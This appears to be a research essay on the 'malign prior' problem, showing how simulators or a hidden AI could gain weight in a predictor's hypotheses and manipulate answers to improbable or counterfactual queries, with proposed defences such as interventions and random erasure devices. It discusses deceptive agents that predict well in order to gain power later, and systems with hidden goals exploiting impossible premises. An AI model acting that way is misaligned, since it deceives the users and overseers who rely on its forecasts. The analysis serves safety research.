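Simulators can also ignore everything except important decisions, as Xu argued, and these tend to produce predictable questions. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* adds that simulators with very different goals would all gain if the users handed power to an AI whose job is to work out what the likely simulators want and then provide it. These simulators could therefore focus on the same few decisions, such as how to build the next AI.

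The simulators do not need to predict the exact premise. If they spread their efforts evenly over a thousand possible premises, they lose only about 10 bits of their gain.

Besides foresight, p has to include whether manipulators want to influence the users and can produce the observation. Hubinger and colleagues note that not every malign superintelligence would care about fooling people who consult a predictor. If one in ten would care, and those had a one-in-five chance of matching the query, p would be 1 in 50.

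These probabilities are the predictor's own estimates. Real simulators might know the query perfectly, but they gain nothing from this unless the predictor expects them to know it. A predictor that has no idea what simulators would do will spread its probability over many possible displays, so each gets little.

### Whether simulators pay for random details

Even a predictable question comes with details nobody could foresee, such as an author's name or the date of an article. Commenters on a post by Matolcsi (2024), *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argued at length about whether simulators are at a disadvantage here.

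In this post, Matolcsi proposes that if humanity survives, it should run simulations in which a young AI has just taken over a planet, and reward the AIs that let their humans live. An AI that really had taken over could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to spare the people around it.

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, objected that the simulators would not know which AI to simulate, because they could imagine an enormous number of plausible civilisations and AIs. If they are uncertain by N bits, they can give any particular world only about 2^−N of their effort. An AI that examines its surroundings should therefore multiply the probability that it is in a simulation by 2^−N. To make up for this, the simulators would need to run about 2^N simulations, far more than their resources would allow.

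Soares compared the simulators' problem to a box of gas that started out squeezed into one corner and has long since spread through the box. It is easy to make up a plausible arrangement of the particles, but if you ran the motion backwards from there, the gas would almost never return to the corner. Simulators who invent plausible worlds would likewise spread their efforts over vastly more arrangements than a real history could produce.

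Matolcsi answered that the AI has the same problem. It does not know which worlds are real, so the details it observes are just as surprising if its world is real. Suppose half of all civilisations succeed in aligning their AI, and each of these runs two simulations of a world where AI takes over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so a newly created AI should think it has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. It then learns the strength of gravity on its planet, how many eyes its creators have and their leader's name. If it would expect these facts equally in a simulation and in reality, they don't change the two-thirds, because the factor of 2^−N applies to both hypotheses and cancels.

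Both of them have a point. Random details lower the likelihood of the true hypothesis too, as Matolcsi said, and the effect cancels completely if simulators choose details with the same probabilities as reality does. If their probabilities differ, the simulation hypothesis takes an extra penalty. On average, this penalty is the surprisal of real details under the simulators' probabilities minus their surprisal under the real ones. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.

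For example, suppose it rains on a quarter of days, but the simulators think it rains on half of them. A day's weather has an average surprisal of 0.81 bits under the true hypothesis and 1 bit under the simulators' hypothesis. The simulators' hypothesis therefore loses 0.19 bits a day to the true one, or about 69 bits over a year if each day's weather is independent. Simulators who know the right frequency lose nothing, although they are no better at guessing whether it will rain on a particular day.

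The disagreement is therefore about how closely simulators can match reality's probabilities. Matolcsi proposed settling it with a bet, and he convinced Soares on this point while they were working out the terms. Instead of inventing a civilisation, simulators could watch real ones in their part of space, wait until one is about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that one as their sample. Its details would then come from real physics.

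Another commenter, dxu, was not persuaded, and argued that most of the histories simulators consider plausible never happen anywhere. A good reasoner should therefore expect most simulations to look wrong in some way, and treat a world that looks right as evidence that it is not in a simulation. Soares agreed that it would be hard to fool a superintelligence with an invented world, but thought this mostly didn't matter because simulators could still use real aliens.

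Watching real civilisations helps simulators less when the query is improbable. They can copy a civilisation's history, including the random details, but the query's premise has probably never happened there, so they have to predict the premise from what the users are likely to ask.

### A hundred coin tosses

Suppose a query lists the results of a hundred tosses of a fair coin. Any particular sequence, whether it is all heads or has no pattern, has a probability of about 1 in 10^30 under the true hypothesis, a surprisal of 100 bits.

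Simulators have little reason to interfere with ordinary coins, but they might want a striking result or expect users to ask about one. Suppose they leave the coins alone 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise stage one of ten striking sequences, such as all heads, all tails or strict alternation. A hundred heads then has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 (13 bits) under the planted hypothesis, compared with 1 in 2^100 (100 bits) under the true one. The planted hypothesis gains about 87 bits on the true one, so if it started at one in a million, it is now about 10^20 times as likely.

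A particular patternless sequence can come up only if the simulators leave the coins alone. Its probability under the planted hypothesis is 0.999 times its probability under the true one, so observing it slightly lowers the planted hypothesis's weight. A hundred heads is just as improbable under the true hypothesis, but observing it raises the planted hypothesis's weight.

In practice, a hundred heads would probably not make a predictor assign a high probability to simulators either, because a coin with heads on both sides explains the result perfectly. If one coin in a thousand had two heads, this explanation would be ten million times as likely as the planted hypothesis.

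The patternless sequence is safe only as long as nobody has a reason to choose it. Suppose the users published it last week and now tell the predictor to assume that the coins matched it. Simulators who have read the publication know which result to stage. The sequence's connection with the users makes it foreseeable, even though it has no pattern.

If simulators understand the users well, the best they can do is produce each premise about as often as the users would ask for it. The planted hypothesis then gains according to how much more likely the users were to ask about something than the world was to produce it. Most of this gain comes from the parts of a query that follow from the users' purposes. Details that users choose as randomly as the world does add the same surprisal under both hypotheses, so they don't change the odds.

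A query about a complete solution to alignment next month might have a surprisal of 70 bits under the true hypothesis, with 30 from the solution itself and 40 from the author, date and opening sentences. If the simulators think there is a 1 in 4 chance that users will ask for such a solution, its surprisal under the planted hypothesis is 2 bits. If they also choose the details with realistic probabilities, the details add the same 40 bits. The planted hypothesis then gains 28 bits, rather than the 68 it would gain if the simulators had predicted the details exactly.

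Invented details can sometimes favor one explanation over another, though. A fake article may look more like something written for a predictor than like real journalism, and *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* leaves open whether even careful fakes would fool a superhuman model. Clumsy details would strengthen the explanation that the text is a prompt, and also the planted hypothesis if the simulators know how the users write.

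### The floor with imperfect foresight

If a planted hypothesis starts at one in a million and simulators have only a 1 in 100 chance of foreseeing the query, its probability floor is 1 in 100 million. When the query's natural probability is 1 in 10 million, the planted hypothesis then gets a 9% share, compared with 91% if simulators were certain to foresee the query.

The floor moves from about 20 bits to 27, which allows one more condition with a probability of 1 in 16, but not two. For a one-in-a-billion query, the planted hypothesis would still have 91% of the weight. Its share would fall to 1% only if the simulators' chance of foreseeing the query were about 1 in 100,000.

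A hidden AI can start with a much higher prior probability. If the predictor assigns a 20% probability to one already existing, a 1 in 100 chance of matching the query lowers the floor, the natural probability below which a premise is more likely than not to get a manipulated answer, from 25% to 0.25%. A premise with a natural probability of 1 in 1,000 is still below that floor and would get a manipulated answer about 71% of the time.

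## How much weight manipulated hypotheses start with, and whether it can be removed

The examples so far mostly gave the planted hypothesis a made-up starting share of one in a million. The real figure matters because conditioning only multiplies the share a hypothesis already has. Five conditions with a probability of 1 in 16 each canceled starting odds of 2^−20, but odds of 2^−100 would take twenty-five. If the planted hypothesis starts at zero, no query can raise its share above zero. If it starts ahead of the true hypothesis, most answers are manipulated even when the query is ordinary.

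For a hidden AI, the starting weight is a forecast of how likely such a system is to exist by a certain date. The planted hypothesis's starting weight is harder to estimate because, under the universal prior, it depends on the lengths of programs that nobody can write down.

### Comparing the programs

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) starts from Wei Dai's breakdown of what each hypothesis's program must contain. The program for the true hypothesis has to specify the universe's laws of physics, its starting conditions, and a pointer, which is a set of instructions for finding a particular data stream in that universe. The program for the planted hypothesis has to specify the physics and starting conditions of the simulators' universe, and a pointer to the copy they run. The simulators and their computers develop as the program runs, so the program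 doesn't have to describe them separately. If the two universes have the same physics, as Dai assumes for simplicity, the programs could be about equally long.

Dai adds that the simulators could run a trillion copies, which would together far outweigh the original. Wyeth denies that this multiplies the simulation's weight by a trillion. A program has to specify which copy it reads from, and picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits. If all the copies are equally hard to find, each gets about a trillionth of the weight a single copy would have, so the total stays the same.

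For Wyeth, the question is then whether the simulators' physics takes more bits to describe than the location of one predictor in our universe. The simulators have the advantage Xu described. They copy only the data of decision makers, whereas the true hypothesis must specify that its data come from a sensor attached to a predictor rather than from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust.

Anything that makes predictions about our universe must be a machine or a brain somewhere inside it, but the universal prior, according to Wyeth, does not assume that it is running on a computer. It therefore assigns a low probability to its data coming from a computer's sensors. That probability is higher in a universe full of beings who look for predictors and copy their data.

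This point changed Wyeth's mind. He had thought that the universal prior is correct, so if it gives simulators significant weight, people should too, and nobody is being attacked. He now thinks that the prior has an error that simulators might be able to exploit, but he still doubts that they would succeed. Their universe has to be simple, and it has to produce intelligent life fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time could be long. Its inhabitants also need a great deal of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes, and Wyeth suspects that this wish rests on a philosophical error. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

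Small changes in these estimates have enormous effects on the starting weights. Suppose our universe takes 500 bits to describe and the pointer to one sensor takes another 400, for a total of 900. If the simulators' universe takes 600 bits and the pointer to the right copy takes 250, the planted hypothesis is 50 bits shorter than the true one and starts with about 10^15 times its weight. If their universe takes 700 bits instead, the planted hypothesis is 50 bits longer, and the true one starts with about 10^15 times as much weight. Xu's range for a universe that produces intelligent beings is 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits. That range is too wide for us to tell whether the planted hypothesis's starting share is close to one or far too small to matter.

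Xu partly answers this. His argument requires simulators in only one universe, not in most simple ones, as long as that universe is simple compared with the other programs that predict the data equally well.

### Whether simulators can reach the output

A program that simulates a universe also needs a rule for what to print. *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* records a 2021 argument between Christiano and Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, over whether the universe's inhabitants could control what this rule reads.

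Christiano imagined our own descendants as the simulators, living in a universe that runs on a very small Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that follows a table of rules. Cohen objected that they could not know what the machine prints. Suppose the table has 80 entries, and each could equally well print a 0, print a 1 or print nothing. There are then 3^80 possible printing rules, and all of them produce the same world for the people inside. However intelligent they are, they can't do better than chance at guessing the rule. Cohen concluded that sensible agents would not spend resources on such a guess, so a program would need extra bits to make them do so.

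Christiano replied that a camera has an even bigger problem. None of the 3^80 rules would print what a camera on Earth records, because finding that camera requires many additional rules. The people who built it also knew nothing about the machine and did nothing to make its data easy to find. Simulators can try to make their data easy to find. They could arrange star-sized clumps of matter into a message, encode it in the most energetic events in the universe, or build a quadrillion cameras. They can do several of these at once, and they can ignore any printing rule that nobody could control. Christiano thought the camera gained little advantage from existing earlier, in a less cluttered universe.

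Christiano also argued that simulators need very little commitment to the project. If a civilisation decides to attempt it with a probability of only 1%, the planted hypothesis loses about 7 bits of prior weight. Cohen thought that Christiano was replacing goal-directed behavior with coin flips, and that the lost bits would add up over many such steps.

Christiano's comparison with the camera seems to answer the claim that simulators must be worse at getting their data printed. But it does not show that simulators would try, and the share of weight that manipulated hypotheses start with also depends on whether they try.

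Different simulators might also want opposite things and cancel each other out. Xu replies that weight falls exponentially with program length, so one simple universe might dominate any particular decision. If a hundred universes had equal weight, each could agree to interfere with 1% probability, getting a hundredth of the influence on average without fighting over it.

### A version that needs no program lengths

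Matolcsi avoids most of this by having his oracle count copies of itself. Decisions about interstellar war are rare, but simulating one can take very little computation, because the simulation only has to contain the oracle and what it observes. There could be millions of these simulations for every real decision, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in one. If the universe is infinite, the oracle needs some way to weight infinitely many copies, and the universal prior is one option. This version doesn't require the simulators to have simple physics. They could live in a universe much like ours and run more simulations.

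The oracle still has to infer what the simulators want. Several readers objected that it can't, because being in a simulation is equally good evidence for every possible goal. One reader pointed out that the humans might win the war and then run simulations to push the oracle's advice back in their favor. Matolcsi agreed that this part of his argument was speculative, but he expected a superintelligent oracle to learn something about which goals are common, and even a slight tendency toward some goals could affect its advice. He also thought the argument probably has no practical importance, at least in the near future.

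This version makes it easier to see why a predictor might give non-negligible weight to hypotheses involving simulators. It does not improve the estimate of the share, which now depends on how many civilisations run such simulations and why.

### Simulators who cannot run the prior

The universal prior is uncomputable, so simulators in a computable universe can't compute it. At best, they can study the approximations that other civilisations use, which may put them in an awkward position.

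The simulators might simulate the world in which a predictor runs to see how it will react to their messages. But the predictor has to consider the simulators' universe as one of its hypotheses, so the simulation contains a copy of that universe, which contains the simulation again, and so on. Each layer runs more slowly than the one around it, because the outer layer has many other things to compute. When the simulated predictor reads a message from the simulators' universe, the simulators sent that message long ago, so they find out which message would work only after the time to send it has passed.

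Practical predictors also have to limit how long a program may run. A program that simulates a whole universe before it prints anything useful would be one of the first to be excluded. On this view, the simulators can influence the universal prior, which nobody can use, but have little influence over any predictor people would build.

The simulators might not need to run the nested simulation, though. A chess player can often anticipate an opponent's move without simulating the opponent's brain, and simulators could likewise reason in general terms about what a predictor would believe. Xu adds that the simulators could influence a large number of universes, and that most of the effort of studying other civilisations doesn't grow with that number. He concedes that the simulators would need more effort if users' decisions depended on precise historical details, because their simulations would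 then have to be very precise.

A limit on running time that removes the simulators would usually also rule out a full simulation of our own universe, as one commenter noted in a comment on Wyeth's post. The predictor would then rely on whatever fast program happened to fit the data. That program might itself be a method of prediction, with its own prior and possibly its own goals. Another commenter did not mind this, as long as the program predicted well.

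The nested simulation is a serious problem for simulators who need exact knowledge of a predictor. It is a smaller problem for Matolcsi's version, in which the oracle and the simulators only have to make reasonable guesses about each other.

### Whether experience wears the share down

A predictor that keeps expecting simulators to interfere will keep being wrong if they don't exist. In *We can imagine two regimes*, Christiano (2015) considers an AI that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation. Such an AI could make tens of thousands of errors, but he would call this a failure of learning, because after about a hundred errors a good learner should have worked out the general rule that it is not in a simulation.

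Bayes' rule can remove the planted hypothesis's weight even if it starts at 99.999%, or odds of about 100,000 to 1 in its favor. If the hypothesis gives an even chance of interference at each important decision, every decision that passes normally halves those odds. After 17 such decisions the true hypothesis is ahead, and after a hundred the odds against the planted hypothesis are about 10^25 to 1. But if the hypothesis gives interference only a one-in-a-million chance each time, a hundred normal decisions lower its odds by just 0.01%. A hypothesis in which the simulators are waiting for one particular decision also keeps almost all its weight until that decision comes.

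*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) states a well-known guarantee about learning with the universal prior. If some program generates the data without any randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the data, even if the data never ends. The guarantee limits how many mistakes there are, but not when they happen. A commenter under Wyeth's post made this point about programs with goals of their own, which can predict accurately for any length of time and then make their errors when those errors matter.

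Wyeth thinks that even patient simulators eventually run out of opportunities. A planted hypothesis has to describe the moment when the interference happens, and few moments have short descriptions. For example, fewer than 1,024 can have a description shorter than 10 bits. As the moments with short descriptions pass, planted hypotheses need longer descriptions and lose weight. But this happens very slowly, because only about 20 bits are needed to pick out any one of a million moments. Wyeth therefore expects that fear of simulators could still influence a predictor for many years, especially around important events.

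Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early alignment researcher, questioned whether the AI's belief would be a mistake. If distant superintelligences can manipulate an AI only when it correctly predicts that they are running millions of copies of it, they have a reason to run those copies, and doing so would take few of their resources. A method that corrects only false beliefs would then not correct this one.

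Christiano answered that the AI goes wrong earlier, when it treats itself as equally likely to be any of its copies. A predictor based on the universal prior does not have to do this, because its hypotheses include simple predictors that reject the simulation argument. If one of these takes 20 more bits to describe than its rivals, it still starts with about a millionth of their weight, and it can gain on any rival that keeps predicting interference that never comes. Christiano said only that the probability of being in a simulation could not be absurdly close to 100%, and left open whether it would be 50% or 99.999%.

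Learning also helps least with queries that condition on improbable observations. Hubinger and colleagues note that nobody can directly check a forecast of what people would do in a world that never existed. So a manipulated hypothesis that fits the real data perfectly, and errs only when given an imaginary premise, never loses weight for those errors.

### Two ideas of where the data come from

If neither argument nor experience reliably makes the share small, users might try to build a predictor whose hypotheses never include simulators. Hubinger and colleagues think whether this would work depends on how the predictor represents its camera, the source of its data.

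Manipulated hypotheses start with exactly zero weight if the predictor's target is one specific physical process, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". The predictor can be uncertain about details, such as which pages the collection software missed, but it considers only physical processes that exist in the world today. Its model of the world may even include someone elsewhere running a perfect copy of those websites, but this doesn't affect its forecasts because the copy is not what it is predicting.

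Alternatively, the predictor might infer what process produces its data and predict that process's output. Hubinger and colleagues call such a predictor a general inductor, and Solomonoff's method is an example. A simulated copy of the websites fits the data as well as the real websites do, so the predictor gives it some of the weight.

Users would want the predictor with the fixed camera, but ordinary training can't distinguish it from the other one, because both make the same forecasts and get the same score as long as the simulated data match the real data. Which one emerges depends on which is easier to produce by training.

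Thinking about simulators does not improve a predictor's score, so one might hope that it will not waste capacity on them. Hubinger and colleagues see a problem with this hope: if training produces a very general method that searches through all sorts of explanations for the data, simulators will come up in the search without any capacity set aside for them. Hubinger and colleagues also think a general inductor is probably the simplest kind of predictor, because it works out what its camera is from the data, whereas a predictor with a fixed camera needs a built-in description of which cameras count as physical.

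Trying to avoid the general inductor could lead to something worse. Hubinger and colleagues warn that one of the simplest systems that behaves as if it had a fixed camera may be a deceptive agent, which has its own goal and predicts well only because this helps it gain power later. Such an agent can work out which forecasts serve its goal, so it needs no built-in account of where the data come from. But it needs a built-in description of the goal, so it is not clear that it would be simpler overall.

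Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting the training data as straightforwardly as possible, so that the correct description of the camera is short. Another option is to split the system into a main predictor, which would forecast the state of the world, and a separate model, which would translate that forecast into the data the camera would show. Training the second model with a strong penalty for slow computation might make it hard for that model to become a general inductor. But they do not expect conditioning and basic training methods to solve the problem. They think that to be confident, developers would probably need tools that let them look inside the predictor and see which kind it is.

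### Refusing to be influenced

A predictor might also consider simulators but never let them affect its answers, which would give them no reason to run copies of it. Similarly, someone known never to pay blackmailers gives them little reason to make threats. Hubinger and colleagues mention this possibility but doubt it would work for a pure predictor. Refusing blackmail means accepting harm now to discourage threats in general, and a system whose only objective is accurate forecasting has no reason to do that. Developers would have to train something more like an agent, which is what they were trying to avoid by building a predictor.

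Commenters under Wyeth's post disagreed about whether even an agent could remove this weight. One argued that the malign prior is a problem of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. In his view, if an agent would ignore the simulators, simulating it achieves nothing, so the agent should conclude that nobody is simulating it. He admitted that he could not make this argument mathematically precise.

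Another commenter replied that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and the planted hypothesis is already part of those beliefs. The agent may not notice a blackmailer, only that its model now predicts disaster after most of the available actions. It cannot dismiss those predictions on the grounds that its beliefs are "out to get you", since that is also a belief. This reply seems right for any predictor that produces forecasts without recording which hypotheses they came from.

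Matolcsi would leave the predictor's probabilities for simulators alone and change how people use its answers. In his story, the humans ask how likely the President is to approve of each choice. He thinks this is the wrong question because the decision matters far more if it is real. In the real world it determines who controls a large part of the universe, while in a simulation that takes little compute it affects only whatever the simulators included. The humans should therefore weight each possibility by how much their decision would affect, as well as by its probability.

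Suppose the oracle is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. As in the earlier example, the chance of approval in the real world is 70% after a war and 40% after a surrender, while in the simulation it is 0% and 100%. If the oracle weights the two cases by probability alone, it gives approval a 0.07% chance after a war and a 99.94% chance after a surrender. If it also weights them by how much the decision matters, and the decision matters a million times as much in the real world, reality counts for about a thousand times as much as the simulation, despite being about a thousand times less probable. The weighted figures are then about 70% for war and 40% for surrender, so the simulators have almost no effect.

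Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. He thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a short simulation of someone writing about simulations, and that it might end with a message of thanks in the sky. But he would turn down a $100 bet on the message appearing, because money would be worthless to him in a simulation about to end.

To weight the possibilities like this, users need to know which part of a forecast comes from which hypothesis, but an ordinary predictor gives them only the combined forecast. They also have to judge how much is at stake in each case. Matolcsi notes that some simulations could be very large or offer rewards in the simulators' own universe, but he thinks real decisions would still matter much more on the whole.

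One of his readers suggested building these priorities into the oracle, so that its objective includes only its accuracy for its makers in the real world, and not its performance in simulations. This would have much the same effect as a fixed camera, and developers would face the same difficulty in training it.

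## Counterfactual premises, impossible conditions and interventions

An improbable query strengthens manipulated hypotheses because the predictor treats the premise as evidence about where its data come from. People who say "suppose X" often don't mean X as evidence. When the woman in the earlier example found her hall dark, the chance that her kitchen had no power rose from one in a thousand to about one in eleven. If she had unscrewed the bulb herself, the hall would still have been dark, but she would have learned nothing about the kitchen.

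An intervention, such as unscrewing a bulb to darken a hall, sets a variable to a value without treating that value as evidence about its causes, whereas an observation, such as finding the hall dark, does count as evidence about them. A user may also ask the predictor to suppose something that contradicts its data, such as a war in a year recorded as peaceful.

### Observing a premise or imposing it

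Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed a theory of causation that uses diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. A diagram of a query needs four items: the source of the data, the records so far, the premise and the answer. The source is either the real world or a group of simulators. It produces the other three items, so it has an arrow to each. The premise also has an arrow to the answer.

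When a predictor observes the premise, the premise is evidence about its source. If simulators would produce this premise more often than the real world would, they become a more likely source, and the forecast of the answer changes accordingly. A premise that contradicts the records usually shifts the probabilities of the sources more, because the source has to be one that would produce both the premise and the records. An intervention deletes the arrow from the source to the premise. Because the user has set the premise, it carries no information about the source and can affect the answer only through the arrow from the premise to the answer.

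In symbols, H stands for a hypothesis about the source, and do(X) is Pearl's notation for an intervention that sets X:

P(answer given X) = sum over H of P(H given X) × P(answer given X and H)

P(answer given do(X)) = sum over H of P(H) × P(answer given do(X) and H)

The weights in the second line depend on the real records but not on the premise. In the earlier table, observing a premise with a 1 in 10 million chance in the real world raised the probability of the planted hypothesis from 1 in a million to 91%. If the user imposes the same premise, that probability stays at 1 in a million.

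An intervention doesn't help when a manipulated hypothesis already has a high prior probability. If the predictor assigns a 20% probability to a hidden AI already existing, the intervention leaves that probability at 20%, and about a fifth of the predictor's answers come from that hypothesis.

Interventions also can't replace observations in every query, because users often want the predictor to infer causes from effects. Someone who conditions on a trustworthy website carrying an article called "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" hopes the predictor will infer that somebody found a solution. Imposing the title instead wouldn't change anything that happened before it, so nobody in the predicted world would have found a solution and the article wouldn't contain one. The user would have to impose a cause of good research, such as a well-funded programme, and let the predictor forecast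 what it finds.

Even then, the user has to accept whatever answer comes back. If only one such programme in a thousand would find a solution and the user discards every answer without one, they are conditioning on success after all. This can multiply the odds of a planted hypothesis by up to a thousand.

### Counterfactuals about a particular case

An intervention can concern cases in general, while a counterfactual in Pearl's sense concerns a particular case in which something else actually happened. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) gives the standard procedure: infer the unobserved background conditions from what actually happened, replace the action, and predict the result using the same causal mechanisms.

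Suppose a recording shows a car braking sharply, and an engineer asks what would have happened if it had not braked. A predictor that treats "the car did not brake" as an observation will probably infer that the road was clear. A predictor following the counterfactual recipe first infers from the actual braking that somebody was probably crossing the road. It then keeps that person there, removes the braking and predicts a collision.

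The predictor works out the likely source from real data before the premise is introduced, which protects it from manipulated hypotheses that happen to suit the premise. A false premise can change what happens next in the predicted world, but it cannot make simulators more likely.

### A war that never happened

Hubinger and colleagues discuss what could happen when a predictor simply conditions on a false past. A nuclear war in 2020 would have set back AI development, so researchers who survived it might have had many years to work on alignment before a powerful AI appeared. But a predictor trained on data up to 2022 has clear evidence that no such war happened. It could interpret the condition as a request for a counterfactual past and predict what would have followed. It could also treat the war as fiction, or as a sign that deceptive superintelligences manipulated the past.

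Hubinger and colleagues would find the approach very promising if predictors reliably used the first interpretation, because it could yield long periods of research in worlds without other AIs. They do not know which interpretation a model would use, and they think trying the approach is fairly dangerous without a good understanding of what the model is doing.

Bayes' rule suggests why. A real nuclear war would not have left two years of ordinary news, so the explanation the user has in mind gets almost no weight. Leaving aside fiction and prompts, suppose the real world would produce both the peaceful records and convincing reports of the war with probability 2^−150, given everything else the predictor knows. Suppose simulators who expected such a question would produce both with probability 2^−10. The planted hypothesis then gains 140 bits from this one contradiction, more than enough to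 overcome starting odds of 2^−100.

A premise can also contradict the predictor's own existence. If the war would have prevented anyone from building the predictor, it may still predict a history in which somebody does. Hubinger and colleagues mention this as a risk for any query about the past, because the predictor may treat its existence as a fixed fact.

One suggested remedy is to remove from the training data everything that contradicts the premise, so that the war becomes improbable rather than impossible. This works only if the predictor doesn't learn that somebody filtered the data and start predicting what would pass the filter.

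Users can also contradict the predictor's knowledge by accident, as when they supply a video that slightly violates the laws of physics. To avoid this, Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing the video indirectly instead of supplying it, for example by telling the predictor to assume that a second AI identifies a dog in the video. The predictor would fill in the details itself, so the user could not get them wrong.

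### When the probability is exactly zero

The probability of an answer given X is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of X. This ratio has a definite value even when X is very improbable, but if X has a probability of zero, both numbers are zero and the ratio is undefined.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, discuss this problem in their proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain data and estimate probabilities without goals of its own. They want to ask it counterfactual questions, such as how likely an event would be if the system's answer were deleted immediately, because a prediction that nobody reads can't be self-fulfilling. The premise can be false, but it has to be consistent with what the system has learned.

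If the condition is impossible, any probability the predictor assigns satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the principle in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. They worry that if a system had hidden goals, it could choose whichever answer served them, and the training objective would not penalise the choice.

One proposal is to ask a second copy of the system whether releasing the answer would cause harm. The second copy would help decide whether anyone should see the answer, but would not alter it. The proposal also includes rejecting queries whose premises are impossible or have a probability below some small threshold, since tiny probabilities can cause numerical errors and give a capable AI room to exploit loopholes.

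Rejecting premises below a probability threshold would also limit the planted hypothesis, although the threshold was proposed for other reasons. By the ceiling derived earlier, if the system rejects every premise with a probability below 1 in 10,000, a hypothesis with a prior probability of 1 in a million can't exceed 1%. This assumes the system estimates the premise's probability correctly.

Under the universal prior, conditional probabilities are defined for any finite record, because some program prints that record. A record of a war followed by two years without any mention of it has a positive probability, so the predictor can calculate what should come next. But the predictor gives most weight to the programs that best explain the contradictory record, and some of these may describe simulators.

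### Believing one false thing

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has designed oracles, looked for a way to make an AI assume something false without believing anything else strange. To show the difficulty, he imagined an agent that is absolutely certain nobody assassinated John F. Kennedy.

If this agent had been in charge of security in Dallas, it would have sent the guards home. After the shooting, it would have dismissed the films as fakes, supposed that the body was a double's, and suspected an enormous conspiracy to hide that Kennedy was alive. Because it could not accept that Kennedy had been killed, it would have concluded that somebody had arranged the evidence. An improbable query causes the same shift towards manipulated hypotheses.

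The agent's forecasts gradually become almost the same as everyone else's, even though it still holds its false belief about 1963. Every investigation fails to expose a conspiracy, so the agent learns to expect that new evidence will also point to an assassination. It may eventually find a perfect conspiracy harder to believe than a freak coincidence, in which Lee Harvey Oswald missed and the president's head exploded at the same moment from natural causes.

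Armstrong wants an oracle to assume that nobody will read its message, and to let this change its forecasts of the future but not its beliefs about the past. If N is the event that nobody reads the message and B is any earlier event, then P(B | N) should be about equal to P(B). The probabilities of later events can change.

His solution is to put a random step between the past and the future, such as a noisy wire that might lose the message or a quantum event that determines whether it arrives. If the message is equally likely to get lost whatever happened earlier, the oracle learns nothing about the past from a lost message. The step does not have to be truly random, but if the oracle can predict it, a lost message becomes evidence about the past and the construction fails.

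Once somebody reads the message, the oracle, like the Kennedy agent, has a belief that the evidence contradicts. Armstrong's solution is to reset the oracle.

The construction keeps manipulated hypotheses from gaining only if the message is as likely to be lost under those hypotheses as under the others. Engineers who build a random device in the real world cannot control how often simulators make their copy of it fire.

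### A device that erases the answer

Suppose a random device has a one-in-a-million chance of erasing the predictor's answer before anyone can read it. The users tell the predictor to assume that the answer will be erased, and then ask their question. The predictor forecasts a world in which nobody reads its answer, but the users nearly always get to read it because the device almost never fires.

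The table shows how the probability of a planted hypothesis changes from one in a million, depending on how often the device fires in the simulators' copies.

| Erasures in the simulators' copies | Likelihood ratio | Share after observing an erasure | Share after imposing an erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 1 in a million |
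| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 1 in a million |
| every copy | 1 million | 50% | 1 in a million |

If the simulators copy the device faithfully, conditioning on an erasure doesn't change the odds of the simulation hypothesis, even though an erasure is very improbable. If they run only worlds with an erasure, conditioning on one raises those odds a millionfold. Simulators who foresee the premise have a reason to do this, because users only ask what follows an erasure, and a copy without one has no influence on the answer.

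The users can reduce the risk by making erasures more common. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, the users lose 1% of their answers, but simulators who always stage an erasure multiply their odds by only 100, so their share is only about 0.01%. If the device erases half the answers, the simulators can at most double their odds.

Hubinger and colleagues consider a similar scheme as a way to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts. Telling the predictor to assume that people ignore its output would be risky. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the predictor might infer that a deceptive AI has already taken over. They would rather have people commit in advance to letting a random number generator, such as a quantum device, decide whether they look at the output. If the users make this commitment, or are at least willing to, the predictor has no reason to assign it a low probability.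 A hidden AI also could not control the result of a truly random device.

But users can specify only what people observe, and a device that looks random may not be. The predictor might infer that a hidden AI hacked the generator or tricked people into trusting a fake one. Simulators don't need to hack it, because they can write any number they like into their copy. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that in practice this kind of query still makes a manipulator more likely.

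Like the simulated Bill Gates, the people in the predicted world could become suspicious, because they see an event that almost never happens in reality but is certain to happen in this kind of forecast.

The scheme has another weakness if the predicted world contains other predictors. One of them might work out what the erased answer would have said, and people might act on that, so the answer would affect the world even though nobody had read it. Hubinger and colleagues are therefore generally pessimistic about assuming that the output goes unread, and think users probably need to specify a world with no powerful AIs.

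Even if an erasure scheme works perfectly, its forecast may be for the wrong situation. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who asks a question and reads the answer knows that the answer was not deleted. For example, he describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed. If the oracle reports 10%, investors lose interest and the chance really is 10%, but if it reports 90%, the company attracts money and effort and the chance really is 90%. A forecast for a world in which no answer is announced may match neither.

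Heitzig would have the oracle predict what happens after people read its answer, and give a set of probabilities according to a fixed rule. It would report the smallest set that consists of exactly the probabilities readers could bring about by acting on some part of it. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption, this set is a range from the probability if the oracle says nothing to the self-fulfilling value people would reach by asking repeatedly. Because the rule determines the answer, the oracle doesn't choose between 10% and 90%.

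His proposal still needs to distinguish observation from intervention. The oracle has to predict what would happen if it gave each possible answer, including answers it would almost never give. If it treated such an answer as an observation, it might infer that it had malfunctioned. Heitzig notes that an oracle should treat its report as an intervention if it models the report as the result of causes such as its own parameters.
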